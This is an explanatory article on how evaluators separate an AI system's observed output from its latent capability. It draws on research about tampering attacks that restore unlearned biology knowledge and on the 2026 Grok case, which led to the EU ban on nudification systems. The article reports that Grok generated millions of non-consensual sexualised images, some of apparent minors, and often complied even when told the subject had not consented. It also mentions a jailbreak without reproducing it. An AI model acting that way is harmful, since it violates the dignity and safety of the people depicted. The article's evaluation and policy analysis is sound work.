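# Testing AI systems for what they could generate, and whether their safeguards hold

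## What is the difference between what a model produces and what it could produce?

AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, how well it performs and what harm it could help someone do. Developers evaluate systems before releasing them, and outside researchers, auditors and regulators evaluate them too. Generative systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, are hard to test. Testers see responses only to the requests they make, while users will make millions of others, some of them to get harmful material. A system may therefore be able to produce harmful material even if it produced none during testing.

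This gap now matters in European law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act to prohibit certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material (realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person, made without their consent) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including wholly synthetic material. The prohibition applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. If a system refuses an inspector's request for such material, the inspector still has to work out why it refused.

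### Observed output, propensity and capability

Observed output is what a system has produced, in use or in a given test. Propensity is how often a system produces something in ordinary use. Capability is what a model can be brought to produce with reasonable effort, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. Elicitation is evaluators' term for deliberately trying to bring out a model's full capability in a test, for instance by rewording requests, supplying worked examples or briefly retraining the model.

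How much hazardous biology knowledge a model shows can depend heavily on whether testers simply question it, attack it through its input, or alter its internals. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a language model that Meta publishes for download and applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove capabilities or knowledge from a finished model. They then tested each version with four-option multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. The original model answered 70% correctly. The version with the best overall unlearning score answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give. Five kinds of input attack, in which the researchers searched for text that would bring the knowledge back, raised this to 28% at best. Six kinds of tampering, which alter the model's internal activations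 or its weights (the numerical parameters it acquired in training), raised it to 66%.

The observed output in the plain test was clean, and so was the propensity, since a person asking ordinary questions would have got guesses, but nearly all of the capability remained. Tampering is clearly within reasonable effort for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Customers of a closed service usually cannot alter the weights, so 28% is closer to what they could obtain. Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests even for closed services, because in their experiments the success of brief retraining gave a conservative estimate of what unfamiliar input attacks could achieve.

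*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar distinction using two older terms, competence for having a capability and performance for successfully showing it. Evaluators must choose how reliably a model has to perform before they credit it with the competence. Under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability when its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. This definition suits arithmetic, where one lucky answer proves nothing, better than it suits harmful material. A generator that produces an illegal image once in a thousand attempts might not meet the definition, yet a million attempts would produce about a thousand such images.

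Capability and propensity also differ as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in test theory for the chance that a model succeeds at a task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between them. More capability never lowers that chance. For propensities, the researchers multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, because too little or too much of a tendency can lead to a bad result. For example, a reckless system and an overcautious one would both choose badly between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A capability test looks for the most a model can do, so the model's best attempt counts, whereas a propensity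 test needs requests that resemble ordinary use.

### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus the instructions, filters, interface and account rules around it. Users reach a model through one or more surfaces, such as a website, a phone app, a bot on a social network or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests. A developer can put different additions around the same model on each surface, and some developers sell one model with two levels of safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a capability from being used for harm, ranging from filtering training data to banning accounts.

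Capability, as defined above, belongs to the model, while the observed output comes from the whole system. A test on a phone app therefore supports a conclusion about that app, and only a weaker one about the model behind it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that evaluators study models both with and without additions such as output filters and external tools. Additions can limit what a system can do, but some, such as tools, can extend it. The paper also warns that results from the end of a long development process may reveal little about the base model, especially after the developer has trained it for safety.

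### One request through eight safeguards

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks an image generator for a realistic nude picture of her. Recital 12 of the new EU Regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists kinds of measures that could prevent this, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and procedures for acting on reports. Each kind leaves different evidence for an outside tester to find.

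Training data filtering acts long before the request arrives. A developer who removes nude images from the training data hopes that the model never learns to depict what this user wants. If filtering is the only safeguard, the tester gets an image, probably a clothed or malformed one, instead of a refusal. The same happens on every surface, with every account and in every country.

Refusal training shows a model examples of requests to decline. A tester who makes such a request then gets a short refusal in the model's usual style. The reply may vary between attempts, and the model may comply if the request is reworded. In image products, a language model often reads the request first and passes a description to a separate image generator. The refusal may then come only from the language model, in which case a tester with direct access to the image generator would not encounter it.

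System instructions are text that a product's operator places before the user's message, such as a rule against sexual images of real people. A refusal caused by these instructions looks much like one the model learned in training. A tester can tell that the instructions caused the refusal if the same model fulfills the request through an API without them.

An input filter is a separate program, often a small classifier, that examines the text and the photograph before the model runs. If it blocks the request, the tester quickly sees a standard notice, and may see the same notice after an innocent request that contains a suspicious word. Since the model produced nothing, the test doesn't show what it would have produced. An output filter examines the finished image. The tester waits about as long as an ordinary image takes and then gets a notice or a blank. This suggests the model made something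 close to what the tester asked for, though filters also make mistakes and a single block is weak evidence.

Account rules limit a function to certain users, such as adults who have proved their age or paying subscribers. Two testers who type identical words may therefore get different results, or one may not find the function. Geoblocking restricts a function by the country the user appears to be in, so the same request can fail in one country and succeed in another. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, a commentary on the AI model built into the social network X, criticises geoblocking because it leaves the capability in place. Someone abroad can still make a deepfake picture, which can circulate in the victim's country within minutes.

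Abuse reporting comes last. If it is the only safeguard, the tester gets the picture. Later, after a complaint or after its own monitoring detects the case, the operator removes the picture, bans the account or tightens some other safeguard. A tester who records only the immediate response will find no safeguard, even if the operator bans their account the next day.

Many products stack several safeguards, and the tester usually sees only the first to take effect. When an input filter blocks a request, the test doesn't show whether the model's refusal training would also have stopped it. If the operator later loosens the filter, users reach a model whose other safeguards the test never checked.

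### Four explanations of a refusal

A failed request can mean that the model cannot produce the material, that the developer trained it to decline, that a filter intervened, or that the tester asked badly. System instructions, account rules and country rules are grouped with filters here because they are also part of the product and can change while the model stays the same. The wording of the reply is weak evidence of the cause, since a model trained to decline will often say it "can't" help. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates absent capabilities, which a model can acquire only through further training, from latent ones, which prompting or direct adjustment of its internal activations can bring out. The model is unable to produce the material only if the capability is absent, and when a request fails for any of the other reasons, the capability may still be latent.

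The explanations differ in whether the cause lies in the weights, in the product around them or in the request. A tester can change one of these while holding the others constant.

| Explanation | Same model in another product | Another user | New version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot | Fails there too | Fails for everyone, however skilled | May begin to succeed, if the new training supplied what was missing |
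| The developer trained it to decline | Mostly declines there too, with some variation under different instructions | A persistent or skilled user may get through | Refusals may become more or less frequent |
| A filter intervened | Succeeds wherever the filter is absent | Differs if the filter depends on age, account or country | Little change while the filter stays the same |
| The tester asked badly | The same request fails again | A better-informed user succeeds | The old request may now succeed, as newer models often need less careful instructions |

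Real cases mix these causes. A model may have a weak capability, some refusal training and a filter in front of it. New versions also often come with new filters, so a tester who compares last month's results with this month's may be seeing the effects of both changes. Still, the predictions for each cause differ enough to be useful. If a request fails on the website but succeeds through the API on the same day, with the same version of the model, then the model can do it and some part of the website's system was stopping it.

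It is easy to underestimate how much poor prompting can hide what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could significantly improve its performance. The model's weights had not changed in that time. Anyone who had tested it earlier and concluded that it could not solve the problems this method helps with would have mistaken a limit of their prompts for a limit of the model.

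Showing that a model cannot do something is harder than showing that it can, because no number of failed attempts rules out a later success. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible inputs of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) than particles in the known universe, so testers can never try them all. The worst behaviour a test uncovers is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A long run of refusals puts at most a statistical limit on how often the model would comply with similar requests.

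### From typical behaviour to dangerous capabilities

Early tests for harmful output mostly measured typical behaviour. Researchers gave a model a fixed set of prompts and reported a rate, such as how often its answers were toxic or followed a social stereotype. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite such benchmarks from 2020 onwards, and later ones for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They accept that these scores are informative for monitoring, but object that a score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark and may not separate a tendency from a capability or a refusal mechanism. For example, a model that declines every question about ethnicity will look free of stereotypes on such a test, even if its answers would have contained them.

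The question of what a model could do under pressure became prominent around 2023. In May of that year, Shevlane and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should test separately for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply them harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it did not behave as its developer intended, however well it typically behaves. ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves outside their developers' control. OpenAI and its red-teamers, people who try to make a system fail as a hostile user would, had also tested GPT-4 on cybersecurity operations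 and on buying certain chemical compounds.

These researchers were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so abusive images were well outside their scope. Their reasoning still applies to such images, perhaps more easily. Only testing can show whether a language model can help to build a weapon, but an image generator that renders faces and bodies convincingly already has most of the capability needed to produce an abusive picture, so the main uncertainty is whether its safeguards would prevent it.

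Some interest has since returned to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) focuses on them because, it argues, limits in capability now prevent fewer dangerous behaviours. It disputes that a model's answers to a questionnaire measure how it will act in real use. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They measured mild traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which are quite different from the behaviour of an image generator when a user tries to abuse it.

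## What did the Grok case show about judging a system by its outputs?

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, makes the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X when this case began. Users could reach Grok's image tools by tagging its public account in a post on X, or through the separate website Grok.com and a phone app. The account on X answers in the same thread, where anyone can see the picture. The standalone service keeps pictures private unless the user shares them. In January 2026 outsiders counted the images on X, the company restricted that surface, and testers then obtained similar or more explicit images elsewhere.

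### The flood on X

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" on Grok.com that let users make adult content, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Musk then announced an image and video editing feature on Christmas Eve, according to The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026), though Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* gives 29 December as the launch date. On X, the feature worked on other people's photographs. In *Grok Supercharges the Nonconsensual Pornography Epidemic* (Williams, 2026), a researcher who had earlier studied more than two dozen undressing apps says that typically a woman posted a photo, a stranger replied with a short instruction such as to put her in a bikini, and moments later Grok posted the altered picture beneath it.

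Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

Some of the pictures showed children. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited the sexualisation of children and that some of the offending images had been taken down. Many people read a post by the Grok account as an apology for one such picture, of two girls whose ages Grok estimated at 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written the post because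 a user asked for it, and that xAI itself had published nothing. The post was therefore another output of the system and gave no evidence of what the company knew or planned. On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it.

### Counting the images

Because the Grok account posted in public, outsiders could collect its pictures in bulk. For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that the account had generated between 25 December and 1 January for about 8,500 users, without selecting for content. A Google vision model classified each image by whether it showed a person, that person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini. It detected people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people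 appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images agreed with these proportions, although a sample that small can only confirm a figure like 53% to within about ten percentage points.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that had been in court with Musk since 2023, studied a slightly later period, 29 December to 8 January. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had publicly posted, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), and classified the sample with the help of AI. The table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about three million of all the posted images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children,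 which gives an estimate of more than 23,000 among all the posted images.

Chance has little effect on the larger of these estimates, since a random sample of 20,000 measures a share of 65% to within one percentage point. The estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures, so with sampling error alone, the true total could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. Software judged ages from appearance, so it would classify an adult who looks 17 differently from one who looks 20. In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. A manual check of that group found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, about 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. The two samples cover different days and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

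Different definitions also explain much of the gap between the Center's total and journalists' lower one. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, then reviewed a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center also counted men and children, and its definition covered people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), published on 7 January, reported an analysis of a single day's output by an independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

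A picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so the Center's total would have included an image made for a woman who asked Grok to put her own photo in swimwear. Bouchaud's data on who was tagging Grok suggest that such requests were unusual. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning the account, 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. However, these figures cover all requests, including ordinary questions, and about a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image.

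All of these counts cover pictures that Grok posted, not the requests it refused. A share of 53% or 65% therefore reflects what people asked for as much as how readily Grok complied. If Grok had refused nine out of ten requests to undress someone, but users had made ten times as many, the counts would have been the same. The counts do show, whichever definition is used, that Grok could generate such pictures and that any safeguards against them were failing on an enormous scale. AI Forensics adds that plain requests were enough, so users didn't have to bypass anything.

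### Restrictions on the X account

X first responded by limiting image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, on 8 January (9 January in AI Forensics' timeline). Conger and colleagues report that the number of images then fell significantly. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The paywall restricted which accounts could generate images, so it did not affect what a subscriber would receive. Williams looked through Grok's replies on 13 January and found that it was still fulfilling some requests for intimate images and apparently refusing others. The paywall also did not cover the website, which, according to Futurism, was still generating extremely graphic images for free.

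AI Forensics sampled the X account again on 13 and 14 January. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to under 10%, which the organisation took as a sign that X had added some safeguards. That is probably right, though the measurement cannot show which ones. X did not announce its next restrictions until 14 or 15 January, so the drop began before the public knew of any change except the paywall. An unannounced filter could have caused the drop. So could the loss of free users, if they had made more of the abusive requests, or declining interest after two weeks of condemnation.

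The new restrictions applied to subscribers too. X said that nobody could any longer prompt its Grok account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It added that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the announcement contained two rules with different geographical reach. Everywhere in the world, X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but it blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they are illegal. X did not specify which places this geoblocking covered. A tester who generated such an image in one country could not know whether the safeguard had failed or had never applied there.

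These measures had a visible effect. By 22 January, Conger and colleagues found, the Grok account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The safeguard seems to have been built around particular garments, which left other ways of sexualising a stranger's photograph partly open. An inspector who repeated only the notorious requests to the account would have recorded a nearly complete success and missed that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's website or app. Landers, Cuevas and Craig also reported this gap on 16 January, in *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

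### Retests on the surfaces left open

The magazine WIRED and AI Forensics had drawn attention to the standalone service on 7 January, before any of the restrictions. They found that people were using Grok Imagine, xAI's tool for images and videos, to make far more explicit material than the X account was posting, including full nudity and sexual acts. On X, Grok typically refused to generate nudes, even when its output of images peaked. Several teams had counted millions of public outputs, but those counts therefore understated what xAI's products could produce.

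AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some of it included deepfakes of political figures or images of people who appeared to be minors. AI Forensics reports that it was still finding suspected images of minors on 19 January, and that it referred them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM. The brief does not explain how it selected the conversations, so the "overwhelming majority" finding cannot be generalised to all Grok users. According to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that investigates reports of CSAM, also found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine. Users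 of a dark web forum had boasted of making them.

Journalists ran the most systematic retest. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, describes how nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14 to 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round on 27 and 28 January. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or randomness. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten with samples this small.

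The reporters also made up stories about the people in the photographs and told them to Grok. In 31 of the 45 successful prompts of the first round, they warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said they would use the images to degrade the person. In some prompts they said outright that the subject had not consented. One reporter asked for a friend's sister in a purple bikini, mentioned not having asked her permission, and received the picture. Another told Grok that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and received two more images of him, in more extreme poses than before.

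The Independent does not report a separate success count for the prompts that mentioned a lack of consent, or how many of the 55 prompts contained each kind of warning, so readers cannot tell whether the warnings made Grok less likely to comply. For example, 31 images from 31 prompts with warnings would mean the warnings had no effect, while 31 images from 40 such prompts would be a success rate of 78%, slightly below the overall figure. The test does show that a clear statement of non-consent often failed to stop Grok. This is a serious failure because a real abuser would rarely be so candid, and a system that ignores an admission has little chance of detecting a concealed motive.

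Of the 98 prompts in the two rounds, 24 did not produce a sexualised image of the subject. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others, it didn't respond, returned a generic error or produced pictures of somebody else. The reporters could not always establish why, so it would be wrong to credit all 24 to safeguards.

Reuters ran identical or nearly identical prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined, which shows that a developer could reasonably have stopped such requests. The reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results concern milder images than those AI Forensics had found on Grok.com. The Independent distinguishes the chatbot the reporters tested from the public X account, which was no longer producing images in the same numbers, but does not specify how they accessed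 the chatbot. X and xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

The January tests show that Grok still had the capability after the restrictions, and that the outcome depended on how a user reached it. The most likely reason is that xAI had put different safeguards on different surfaces. Outsiders cannot completely rule out that the surfaces ran different models or versions, because the company did not publish that information. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Landers and colleagues that she could not see into Grok's internal safety systems.

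None of the tests could measure how often people made such images in private. The number of abusive images depends on how many people ask for them and how often the system complies. Reuters estimated only how often it complied, and only for prompts Reuters had designed. The AI Forensics conversations and the forum boasts show that some users did ask, but these came to light through sharing or selection, so they don't show how many did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled public posts, so its estimate left out pictures that people made in the app and kept on their phones. xAI could get the missing number from its own logs. Without those logs, a decline on X could mean that abuse fell or that it moved to the website.

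### From March to October 2026

By then, regulators in several countries had taken up the case. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom on 12 January and California's attorney general on 14 January. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 and began investigating X on 26 January, before the EU had prohibited systems that generate such material. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. California ordered X and Grok to stop generating explicit non-consensual images, and 35 state attorneys general asked xAI how it planned to prevent them.

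AI Forensics noted that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, applied to X but not to Grok's website and apps. It warned that enforcement on X could leave the harmful capability accessible at Grok.com. The January restrictions had already had that effect.

The key evidence in a Dutch case was a demonstration rather than a count of outputs. On 9 March the association Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from one photograph, without any check for consent. On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court cited this test when it ordered xAI and X to stop generating and distributing non-consensual sexual images in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*. One success shows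 very little about how often Grok produces such videos, but it was enough to contradict any suggestion that the safeguards now made them impossible.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED examined hundreds of public links on Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualised, non-consensual images and videos of famous women, including a member of the US Congress. Some were photorealistic. Grok.com does not show when users made each item, so an image online in June could date from before the January restrictions, although some had appeared on X only days earlier. The links most firmly establish that xAI was still hosting the material. The company did not reply to WIRED's questions but removed the items soon afterwards. When WIRED tried two prompts from Grok on other services, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude rejected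 both, while Gemini accepted one.

The same investigation contains the best evidence in the company's favour. Researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation, and their complaints are informative because they had every reason to keep trying. X had said in April that it prohibits users from making explicit non-consensual deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people. xAI does permit sexual content, and Musk has defended upper-body nudity of imaginary adults as comparable to an R-rated film. The product is therefore meant to allow nude pictures of invented adults, and a tester who counts one as a failed safeguard is applying a different standard from the company's. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early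 2026, nevertheless warned prospective investors in May that Grok's more permissive modes carried heightened risks, including non-consensual or exploitative imagery.

Canada's privacy commissioner was less willing to infer that the filters worked. xAI had told the commissioner about technical changes to stop users altering the clothing in photographs and further checks for offending posts. The commissioner found that the company had broken privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards, and that it had not yet shown that the new ones were effective. IBTimes UK calls these findings final, but Clubic calls them preliminary.

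In July the security company Mindgard reported that a simple prompt made Grok generate sexual and violent images without explicitly asking for them. Axios reported in *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* that it could not reproduce the result, because Grok repeatedly refused during its own testing. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and supplied a video of the jailbreak working. The two results are compatible. If a prompt works once in 20 tries on average, a tester who makes ten attempts will see only refusals about 60% of the time. But Axios doesn't say how many attempts either side made, so the success rate can't be determined from its report. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people, which goes further than the images of nude women and body parts that the company described finding.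 Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not comment.

Ofcom published the latest official account, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, on 14 October. Ofcom has gathered its evidence on X and will now determine whether the platform complied with its duties to protect people in the United Kingdom from illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think that X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without proof of age could in some circumstances see pornography on X that was supposed to be restricted to adults. X has since changed its service, and Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints.

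Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Ofcom says xAI still responded to its approaches around January by blocking users of that service from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found no such limit on the app or website on 22 January, so the block may have come later or worked only partly. SpaceXAI has since stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the standalone image tool, and has restricted sexually explicit conversations between its companion chatbots and UK users. Ofcom reports no test of these limits in its update and says it will continue to monitor how the company applies them.

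## Why judge a system by what it could generate, and does the law do so?

Most laws on abusive images apply after someone has made one. Courts can punish the person who made or shared the picture, and platforms may have to take it down. After the Grok case, the European Union added a rule that applies earlier, to the AI system itself. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026), executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called removing content after the harm is done "not nearly enough".

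### The case for acting at the source

Rules for online platforms developed around a division of labour in which users make content and the platform hosts, ranks or removes it. The Just Security commentary on Grok argues that this division breaks down when the platform's own AI makes the picture. The work of removing harmful pictures and banning the users who request them grows roughly in proportion to the number of pictures, and it does not make the next one harder to produce.

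Removal also depends on somebody finding the picture. In EESC Info, the European Economic and Social Committee's publication, Oliver Marsh of the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch gave the example of schoolboys privately sharing altered pictures of their classmates. A platform will rarely learn of those pictures, but a safeguard in the generator can prevent them from being made, whether or not the user meant to publish them.

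Just Security's commentary proposes judging models by their foreseeable harmful use. It draws on product safety, where a manufacturer may be liable for a dangerous design as well as for a faulty item. If a trivial request can produce an illegal image, the design lets anyone repeat the harm, and punishing users one at a time leaves that design in place. The commentary points out that environmental and competition law already deal with harm that builds up from many separate acts.

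The commentary moves between two proposals with different consequences. Under the milder one, a company may offer a capability if proportionate safeguards restrict its use. Under the stronger one, regulators govern the capability in the model, and the commentary even raises the question of whether a capability to make child abuse images should exist at all. The Grok evidence mainly supports the milder proposal. ChatGPT's and Llama's refusals of the Reuters reporters' prompts protected the people in the photographs from those requests, whether or not the underlying models could have made the pictures. The stronger proposal is more persuasive where safeguards are easy to remove, as they often are when a developer publishes a model's weights.

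Dutch organisations disagreed about whether a new law was needed. In ACM's *Dutch regulators, the Dutch Police, and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service welcome*, a statement from the consumer and markets authority, the organisations involved argued that existing legislation mainly allowed action against individual offenders. They wanted a European ban to reach the root of the problem. Offlimits (2025) maintained that existing law, including criminal, data protection and media law, was already sufficient, partly because the providers of undressing websites generate the images themselves, so the law can treat them as more than hosts.

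The Amsterdam court's order against xAI and X in March 2026 partly supports Offlimits, because the court had no EU ban to rely on and still stopped a provider from generating images. But the order followed a lawsuit and a demonstration that Offlimits had to carry out itself, and it covered only one country. Under a general prohibition, victims and associations don't each have to find a suitable legal basis and start again.

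### Objections to a test based on capability

Nearly every capable image model could produce abusive material, so a rule that prohibited the capability alone would catch ordinary photo editors. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes the EU agreement as covering systems "capable of generating" CSAM. Taken literally, this would treat a service with careful safeguards the same as one with none. Supporters of regulation can avoid this result by also considering how easily users can reach the capability. The final EU text does so, and is narrower than the campaigners' summary.

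Capabilities also have lawful uses. Artists depict nudes, doctors use anatomical simulations, and adults can consent to sexual pictures of themselves. Just Security argues that a lawful use is a poor defence when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. It observes that explosives have legitimate uses, but that this does not entitle anyone to sell consumer products containing them. The comparison is imperfect because a seller cannot make an explosive that works only for legitimate buyers, while an image service can grant some requests and decline others. This makes a complete ban on the capability harder to justify than a ban on consumer explosives, but it also makes it harder to justify granting every request.

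Selective refusal has its own drawbacks, mainly because a photograph does not show whether the person in it has consented. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, warn that checking consent can endanger privacy, especially for vulnerable groups such as sex workers. They also expect some lawful content to be lost, since providers have to find measures that block prohibited pictures without blocking permitted ones. For example, a filter that stops all nudity in edited photographs would protect a colleague whose picture someone uploaded without asking, but it would also prevent a model from making the same edit to her own. These drawbacks are a reason to design safeguards carefully, but they are a much weaker objection to safeguards against CSAM, which no consent could make lawful.

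In April 2026, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch supported a ban in *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), but considered it virtually impossible to guarantee that nobody would get around a system's safeguards. It opposed a blanket ban on systems whose safeguards users can bypass only with considerable effort. It argued that a third party who strips the safeguards from a model and builds an application on it should be liable instead of the model's original provider. It was particularly worried that developers who share their models openly would otherwise be liable for whatever strangers did with them.

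This is a good argument for limiting liability, though it would not have helped xAI in January, when plain requests were enough. It also doesn't settle how to classify a method that one person worked hard to discover and thousands then copied from a forum. Copying takes no effort, and the provider can foresee it once the method is public. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann partly address this by asking providers to review their safeguards continuously and let users report weaknesses. A provider that ignores such reports has a much weaker claim to be the victim of determined misuse.

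The last objection concerns vagueness. Seck and Maier, writing about the draft proposals in March, welcomed the recognition that no safeguard can prevent every prohibited image, but found little detail on what would be enough. Two providers could interpret "effective" differently and both believe they were complying. Seck and Maier wanted lawmakers to require detailed explanations of how safeguards work and how well they work, in a form that independent technologists could test.

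A fixed pass mark would give providers more certainty. However, legislators would also have to fix the test requests, and developers could then tune their systems to them. A general standard can become stricter as safeguards improve, which helps because methods change within months. Its uncertainty is hardest on small providers, who may learn only from an investigation that their efforts fell short. Lawmakers chose the general standard. The final Article 5 contains no numerical threshold and no duty to publish the explanations that Seck and Maier had asked for.

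### What the amended Article 5 prohibits

The EU institutions reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the European Parliament voted on 16 June (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). The resulting Regulation added points (ba) and (bb) to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Before that, as Seck and Maier point out, the Act's clearest rule on such pictures was a duty to label deepfakes, which does not prevent anyone from making them.

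Point (ba) of the European Union's text concerns non-consensual intimate material. It applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, where the system generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material. The material must show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity by that person, who must not have explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation. For example, agreeing to pose for a nude photograph is not consent to an AI video based on it.

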